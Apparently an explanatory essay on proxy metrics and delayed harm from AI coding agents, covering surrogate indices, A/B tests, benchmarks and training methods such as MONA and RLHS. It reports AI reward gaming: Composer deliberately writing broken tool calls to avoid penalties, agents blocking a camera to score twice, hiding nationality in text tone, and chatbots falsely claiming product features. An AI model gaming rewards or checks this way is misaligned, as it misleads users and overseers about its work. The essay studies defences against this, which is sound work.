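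The match is impressive because Riverside urged people to take any job quickly, while the other sites emphasised training more. But the sites failed a statistical test of comparability, although the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. Without Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would help with repeated programmes of the same kind as long as nobody designs the next programme to score well on the index.

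### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

The largest direct test of an index against later results comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 experiments on personalisation algorithms, which compared a total of 1,098 test versions with Netflix's existing service. The paper uses the first 14 days of a daily measure to predict its average over 63 days, then tests whether Netflix would have drawn the same conclusion from the prediction as from the actual average.

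The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had a significant effect. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If the index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases and the 63-day results showed none in 79%, the two could agree in at most 92.5%.

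Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were also winners at 63 days (precision). Those launches would have included 65% of all 63-day winners (recall). For every 100 63-day winners, Netflix would therefore have launched about 82 versions, of which 65 were winners and 17 were not, and missed 35 winners. None of the mistaken launches had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

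Zhang and colleagues argue that the early measures are good enough because shorter tests would let Netflix run more experiments. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed winners, and shorter tests could raise its capacity by up to 300%. The calculation assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the new ideas tested are as good as the old ones.

High agreement between early measures and late outcomes can mean even less when the same decision is nearly always right. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that early measures led to the right launch decision in an average of 98.4% of simulated experiments. But launching was right in 79 of the 80 experiments, so launching everything would have done equally well. In the video data, the early effect within a group of users had the opposite sign from the overall late effect 68% of the time. Some of these reversals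 may be noise in small groups, but an average can hide harm to a few customers, such as those who buy during a sale.

The Netflix result is good evidence that two-week measurements can predict two-month outcomes for changes to recommendations, though the first 14 days made up 22% of the period being predicted. A defect that surfaces in the eighth month would not have appeared in either measurement.

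### When early and late results part

In one experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug showed people very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more adverts because the ordinary results had become less useful. Both measures were among Bing's most important, and judging the experiment by them would have meant keeping the bug.

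Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A user who has ten sessions a month and makes two searches in each makes 20 searches in total. If worse results raise the searches per session to 2.5, the total rises to 25. If the frustrated user later cuts back to seven sessions, the total falls to 17.5, but a short experiment ends before that drop. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main criterion for evaluating experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back. It also aims to reduce searches per session, as long as people still complete their tasks.

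Kohavi and colleagues inferred the long-run harm, which the bug itself didn't establish. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked at Google, separate the effect of adverts during an experiment from the final effect after users have changed their behaviour in response. Users can learn to ignore adverts, which Google calls ad blindness, or to give them more attention. According to Sigerson and colleagues, this learned response was still growing after many weeks in Google's experiments on the number of adverts shown on mobile devices, and it roughly followed an exponential curve.

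A hypothetical case shows how such a curve can reverse a result. Extra adverts raise revenue by 10% at once, and growing ad blindness eventually costs 15%:

change in revenue after t days = 10% − 15% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

After 14 days the company sees a gain of 6.9%. The gain disappears around day 66, and revenue settles 5% below where it started. Because the loss begins immediately and follows a regular curve, an analyst could estimate it from the first few weeks. The double charges had no early stage like this, so no curve fitted to the spring data would have predicted what happened in November.

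Sigerson and colleagues collect several more cases in which the size or direction of an effect changed:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than the control group after a year |
| Facebook used fewer quality rules in its ranking | Activity rose in the first month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher after three months |
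| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Still up, but by 2.5% |

Most workshop participants thought that full reversals are rare and that the public literature overrepresents them because they make better stories. Kohavi and colleagues had looked for a Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The participants expected more reversals when a change affects content quality, pricing or aggressive attempts to earn revenue.

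But systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies stop experiments that look very bad and rarely continue ordinary ones for long, so the changes they follow for months are not typical of the changes they test.

### How firms choose their early measures

Because of these problems, many firms prefer a simple measure. The workshop's participants said that the early value of the long-term measure itself, such as daily users in the first week, is often hard to improve on. Managers also want to know why a measure moved, and this is difficult to explain with a complex index. The simple approach works poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products and for radical changes.

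Participants distrusted indices fitted to ordinary customer records. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the two are correlated even if increasing this week's use has no lasting effect. When the music service Pandora compared estimates from such methods with a 21-month experiment on advertising, many were biased and some had the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. Indices can also give misleadingly narrow confidence intervals, which leave out the risk that Prentice's condition is false.

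Past experiments are a better source, but they can also mislead. If one group in an experiment happens to contain keener customers, it will look better on both the early and the late measure. When a firm plots each experiment's early effect against its late effect, the points will therefore form a line even if none of the changes did anything. Sigerson and colleagues note that the line still appears when analysts shuffle the treatment labels at random. One remedy is to split each experiment's customers in two, then take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

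Some firms observe the true outcome during the experiment but find it too noisy to use alone. Chou proposes a weighted average for this case:

decision score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the true outcome

The best weight depends on the quality of the proxy and the size of the experiment. With the values in Chou's simulations, where the true effects on the proxy and the outcome correlate at 0.8, the formula gives the proxy a weight of about 93% with 1,000 users per group, 37% with 5,000 and 11% with 20,000. This is a practical way to balance noise against distortion, but it doesn't help when the outcome arrives months after the experiment ends.

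The workshop's main recommendation for late outcomes is to run at least a few long experiments. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. A few such experiments can show whether an index of early measures can stand in for late outcomes, but fitting an index from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as the index has components, which is more than most platforms have.

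### Training an agent against the index

All these checks use past work, and most of that work was not designed to score well on the index. One workshop participant described what can happen when people start to aim for a high score. In past experiments, customers who were active on day seven also tended to be active on day 60. A team could then raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that activity would no longer mean that customers had found a reason to stay.

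Suppose that 2% of a company's past changes with the highest index score were gamed. Each honest change saved $1,000, and each gamed one cost $20,000 later. The average value was

0.98 × $1,000 − 0.02 × $20,000 = $580

The index has therefore learned, correctly, that a top score is worth $580. A developer now trains an agent to maximise the index. If shortcuts reach the top score more reliably than honest repairs, their share will grow. At 20%, the average value is

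0.80 × $1,000 − 0.20 × $20,000 = −$3,200

The index still predicts a gain of $580, but the actual average turns negative once the gamed share passes 4.8%, long before gaming becomes common. The developer can refit the index only after the late losses arrive, and the next agent will then train against the new version.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) offers some evidence that optimising an index can work. It used an index to choose which customers a company should target, then checked the result against 18 months of revenue. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. By contrast, choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that the index led to results similar to those of a policy learned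 from the true outcomes, although the comparison had low statistical power.

A targeting policy has far less room to game the index than a coding agent does, because it only decides who receives an existing offer, while the agent can write code unlike anything in the past data. The index may therefore remain accurate for a policy that chooses among familiar actions but fail for an agent that searches for new ones.

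### Cursor's Composer

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, directly on early reactions, though most of its training uses artificial sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks in environments built to resemble real use, with rewards for correct and concise code. The team watches for odd habits and adds rewards to correct them, as when the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

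A computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with it, and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for serious declines, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

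Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three results went in the direction Cursor wanted. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals or sample sizes, and they don't say how long an edit had to stay to count. Code survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality.

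Cursor's model, Composer, learned at least two ways to game its rewards. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to deliberately write a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose half of its tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. The true success rate is 60%, but if the model writes a broken call on every hard task, the remaining examples have a 90% success rate. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

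In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never gave Composer enough reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, editing would have declined steeply.

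Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users, however, want their work done and will object if it isn't, so each attempt to game the reward alerts developers to a flaw.

This is plausible for faults that users notice while they work. A user who asks for a change and gets a broken program will probably complain, even if a flawed automatic test would have passed it. But Cursor's two cases don't support the claim much, because both faults lay in how the company turned reactions into rewards. In one case, Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, so users' irritation at them couldn't lower the score. In the other, Jackson and colleagues say the fault was found through monitoring, and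 they don't mention complaints. They also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but that condition is the point in dispute.

Users also react quickly, usually giving feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. But they will still judge the work when it is finished, months before a fault like the retry does any harm.

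The retry would probably have done well on Cursor's measures. The engineer who asked for the fix would have seen the tests pass and had no reason to send a dissatisfied reply. The edit would have stayed in the code from March to November. The customers who paid twice had a reason to object, but they would have complained to the shop.

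## Ways to reveal hidden harm sooner

The shop's customers had no reason to complain until the service charged them twice. The company could have found the fault earlier only by triggering it in a test or reading the code. A developer can also try to remove the agent's incentive to write such code.

### Triggering defects early

Accelerated testing packs a long period of use into a short one. Suppose a defect surfaces after 1,000 days of ordinary use on average. If a test exercises the program 100 times as heavily, then

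chance of triggering the defect in t days = 1 − e^(−100t/1,000)

The chance is 63% after 10 days and 95% after 30. In 30 days of ordinary use it would be 3%.

Speed helps only if someone has written a check for the failure, and the payment test didn't check for a second charge. Fuzzing has the same limitation, because fuzzers mostly look for crashes and a double charge doesn't cause one. Engineers would first have to write a rule that no order may be charged more than once. A fuzzer could then search for sequences of events that break it.

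The test also has to create the conditions that trigger the harm. Load tests raise the traffic, while *fault injection* deliberately breaks something, for example by delaying a confirmation or disconnecting a server. With the one-charge rule in place, a single delayed confirmation would expose the retry. But the number of combinations to try grows quickly. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Microsoft's outage required a combination of conditions that its load tests had missed.

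Many companies also release a change to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles 100,000 payments a day and a defect makes one payment in 100,000 fail. After a full release, the first failure takes about a day to appear. With 1% of the traffic, it takes about 100 days. Gradual release limits the damage from a rare defect but delays its discovery, so it works best against frequent failures. Users who still have the old version also serve as a comparison group, because seasonal changes affect both groups.

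### Simulating later changes to the code

Technical debt has an effect only when someone changes the code, so testing a finished program can't reveal it. Several benchmarks now make agents change the same program many times. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from the histories of 68 open-source Python projects. In each task, agents start from one version of a project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five urgent requirements. Another agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

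After round i, the score aᵢ is the share of the gap to the later version that the agents have closed, measured in passing tests. It is negative if they have broken more tests than they have fixed. The final score gives later rounds more weight:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ, with γ at least 1

An agent that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three rounds has the same plain average as one that scores 0.6 each time. With γ = 2, the declining agent's score drops to 0.51 and the steady agent's stays at 0.6.

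Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, most of which completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two Claude Opus models did so for more than half. Where the models solved the problem, all 20 scored worse than the human developers on an index of maintainability, but 15 followed surface style rules better, so a company that checked only style would have preferred most of the models' code.

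EvoScore is an imperfect measure of maintainability because the target never changes, so an agent that reached it in the first round would get full marks without having maintained anything. The agents also start from code that people designed.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own code through three to eight checkpoints, each with new requirements. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints in total. The instructions describe only how the program should behave, and the agent never sees the tests. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes every part of the tool to handle only Python will have a lot to rewrite when the other languages are added.

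None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if failures on earlier requirements don't count. So in nearly half the cases where its new features worked, it failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. Both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained projects. The comparison is rough because each checkpoint in the agents' runs adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from randomly sampled commits in existing projects.

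It is less clear that erosion predicts later failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of sloppy habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main reason later changes fail, the cleaner code should have passed more checkpoints. The instructions may have distracted the model, or eight checkpoints may be too few for erosion to matter. Until someone knows which, a low erosion score is weak evidence that code will be easy to extend.

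### Simulating a business

Simulations can also reveal the results of business decisions sooner. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy stock for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. Empty shelves lose sales that never appear in the records, and restaurants that receive short deliveries order less weeks later. Each business also has a version in which customers don't react this way. Both versions look identical on the first day, so researchers can compare an agent's behaviour in each to tell whether it is responding to the delayed harm or would have changed its behaviour anyway.

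Bansal and colleagues' simulation makes the harm from short deliveries appear quickly, but the agent still has to trace it and act. They examined 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The agents connected the falling orders with their own short deliveries in 69 of those quarters, and protected all their customers within three days of making that connection in only 12. Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

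The researchers also replayed weeks in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it needed more stock but hadn't ordered enough. Placing the noted orders in the replay raised the value of the quarter by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Simulated customers leave only for reasons the designers thought of. Bansal and colleagues also selected 18 of 42 candidate tasks partly because the delayed harm in them was large enough to matter. Their results therefore show how agents handle delayed harm, but not how often a real business would face it.

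### Auditing a random sample

People can also look for the gaming itself instead of its consequences. Suppose an agent games a share g of its tasks, and auditors recognise each gamed task with probability q. The chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one case is 1 − (1 − gq)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − gq)

| Share of tasks gamed | Audits if auditors recognise every case | Audits if they recognise half |
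|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

At four hours each, 29 audits take one person about three weeks. Comparing outcomes took about 8,150 tasks per group, or three years, to expose an agent that games 10% of its tasks. Outcomes reveal gaming more slowly because many gamed tasks don't fail, and honest tasks fail for many other reasons. Auditors also don't have to wait for failures or find an honest agent for comparison.

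Finding one case doesn't establish how often the agent games its tests. Estimating a rate of 10% to within three percentage points takes about 400 audits, even if the auditors never make a mistake.

If auditors wrongly flag 2% of honest tasks, 29 audits of a completely honest agent have a 44% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If an agent games 1% of its tasks, auditors will flag about 10 gamed tasks and 20 honest ones in 1,000 audits. They can settle many of these cases by demonstrating the harm. In the retry example, they could delay a confirmation and count the charges.

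Gaming that auditors can't recognise is a more serious problem. The figure of 59 assumes that every gamed task has an even chance of being caught. If auditors always spot memorised test answers but never spot a harmful retry, no number of audits will find the retry. A reviewer looked at the retry in March and accepted it. A company can measure its auditors' skill by secretly planting gamed changes in the sample, but these will resemble the kinds of gaming it already knows about.

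Penalties based on audits must be large to discourage gaming during training. If auditors check 5% of tasks and recognise half of the gaming in them, the penalty must exceed 40 times the gain, or 1/(0.05 × 0.5), before gaming lowers the agent's reward on average. Such a penalty also pushes the agent towards the kinds of gaming that auditors miss.

### Holdout groups and records

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but most experiments end within weeks. In a *long-run holdout*, a company keeps some randomly chosen customers on the old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new changes. This can reveal harm that builds up over many small changes. If 20 changes each lower revenue by 0.3%, no single experiment is likely to detect the loss, but the changes together lower revenue by 5.8%.

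The holdout has to be large, though. Given the variation in spending that Lewis and Rao found, a shop with a million customers could barely detect that loss if half of them were in the holdout. If 5% were in the holdout, the shop could reliably detect only a loss of about 13% or more. The company also has to maintain two versions of its service, and customers in the holdout miss any real improvements.

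A holdout from March would have shown engineers, as soon as the sale began in November, that only customers on the new version were paying twice, so the sale alone wasn't the cause. It wouldn't have revealed the double charges any earlier, and engineers would still have had to find the retry among all the changes since March.

Good records shorten that search. For each change, a company can automatically record the agent, the model version, the instructions, the tests and the reviewer, along with an estimate of the task's difficulty made before the work began. This takes little effort, and nobody has to guess later which code an agent wrote. The log should not depend on the agent's own account of its work, which the agent could get wrong or falsify.

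After discovering one problem late, engineers can also use records to find similar ones early. Once they find the retry, for example, they can list every change by the same model version that resends a request and inspect those changes before they cause failures.

### Holding back the reward

A company can also withhold part of a reward until late outcomes arrive, or take it back when harm appears. Suppose it pays a supplier $1,000 for each task that the supplier's agent completes, but holds back $300 for a year. Gaming the tests saves the supplier $100. If a fifth of the harm surfaces within the year and the company traces 30% of that to the right task, the supplier's expected loss is

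$300 × 0.2 × 0.3 = $18

Gaming is still profitable, and to change that the company would have to put more than $1,667 at risk, which is more than the whole fee. Waiting longer would let more of the harm surface, but it would also delay the supplier's payment.

Delayed rewards work poorly for training because developers will have replaced the model by the time the outcome arrives. Taking a reward back is more useful when developers keep successful work as examples for later models. Once developers learn of the double charges, they can delete the retry from the examples or relabel it as a failure. This won't improve the model that wrote the retry, but it will keep the next model from learning to copy it.

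### Training on simulated consequences

Some researchers simulate the outcome so that developers don't have to wait for it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a conversation when it ends, so the rating depends partly on what the chatbot has led them to expect. A chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has a particular feature.

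Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the evaluator's rating of the chatbot until a second model has simulated the shopper's purchase and revealed whether the product meets the shopper's needs. In training, the evaluator was also a language model. Liang and colleagues measured true utility as 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

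In one simulated test, a model trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. When a smaller and less accurate model simulated the outcomes, the utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

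| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Their satisfaction differed only once they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that late feedback can correct a misleading proxy, at least when the outcome is easy to simulate. Here, the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. For the retry, it would have had to include late confirmations during a busy sale. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

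Bansal and colleagues found that rewarding a model for good stock decisions on single products raised its daily scores but lowered its 90-day profit. To train on longer-term consequences, they then restored saved states from mornings late in the quarter, let the model continue four times from each, and rewarded it only if its final profit beat that of an earlier run from the same morning.

In a test over 12 quarters in a business it had not seen in training, the model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. The model's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew its protection from customers an average of once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times before training.

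How the researchers scored the simulated results also mattered. When they rewarded profit in dollars, a run that crashed counted as a $65,000 loss. This made the other runs from the same morning look excellent by comparison, even if they earned over $3,000 less than the earlier run. Rewarding runs based only on whether they beat the earlier one avoided this problem.

### Training on approval

A different approach leaves later results out of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, who work at Google DeepMind, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for a step from everything that follows. With MONA, an overseer predicts how useful the step will be, and nothing that happens later changes the score:

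ordinary score for a step = reward for the step + all later rewards

MONA score for a step = reward for the step + overseer's approval

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the rating to the share of tests passed, so easy tests earn 1.9 and thorough ones 1.5, and the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the tests only for their rating, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the model gains nothing by making its own tests easier.

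The results matched this reasoning. MONA produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests, even though ordinary training produced higher scores on the model's own tests. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

The clearest numbers come from a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original released data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, they cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

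That overseer had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model that had to learn which moves to approve, the best run also showed no cheating, but the agent did what it should in only 11.9% of games. An agent that achieves very little has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and longer training might have improved the result.

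MONA can't prevent gaming that takes a single step. If the agent adds the retry and passes the test in one step, the reward arrives immediately, and only the overseer's disapproval could outweigh it. The reviewer who accepted the change in March would probably have approved it. MONA can also stop an agent from finding good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and suggest trying better monitoring first.

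RLHS shows evaluators the consequences and MONA hides them, so they seem to give opposite advice. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the rewritten text. In their data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text when a fixed copy of the model finished the task and approval depended on how its decision scored, but not when approval ignored the result.

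Liang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the chatbot can't change whether a television has a feature. It can influence what the shopper buys, but not how the purchase is scored in the simulator. A coding agent has more influence because its code is part of what the simulator runs. Farquhar and colleagues still consider training in a simulator somewhat safer than training on real results, because the agent can't learn to exploit anything that exists only in the real world.

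### Whether each check becomes a new target

All of these methods produce new proxies, which an agent may learn to game if a developer trains it to pass load tests, score well on maintenance benchmarks, satisfy auditors or please an overseer. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Developers can keep some measures out of training and use them to decide whether to release a model or investigate it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. But choosing models by a score kept out of training can also inflate that score. If a developer tests 100 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

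Developers can also combine checks with different weaknesses. If three checks each miss 30% of gamed changes and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of those changes get past all three. But if 20% of gamed changes are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least 20% get past, however many similar checks the developer adds.

Some checks make honest work the easiest way to pass. Suppose a test delays payment confirmations and counts charges. Code that retries when a confirmation is late will charge the customer twice and fail, and the simplest fix is to give each purchase a unique key that prevents the second charge. The agent could still write code that detects the mock card processor and behaves well only during tests. But that takes more effort than the proper fix, and an auditor is much more likely to recognise such code as cheating than a simple retry, which many honest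 programmers would write.
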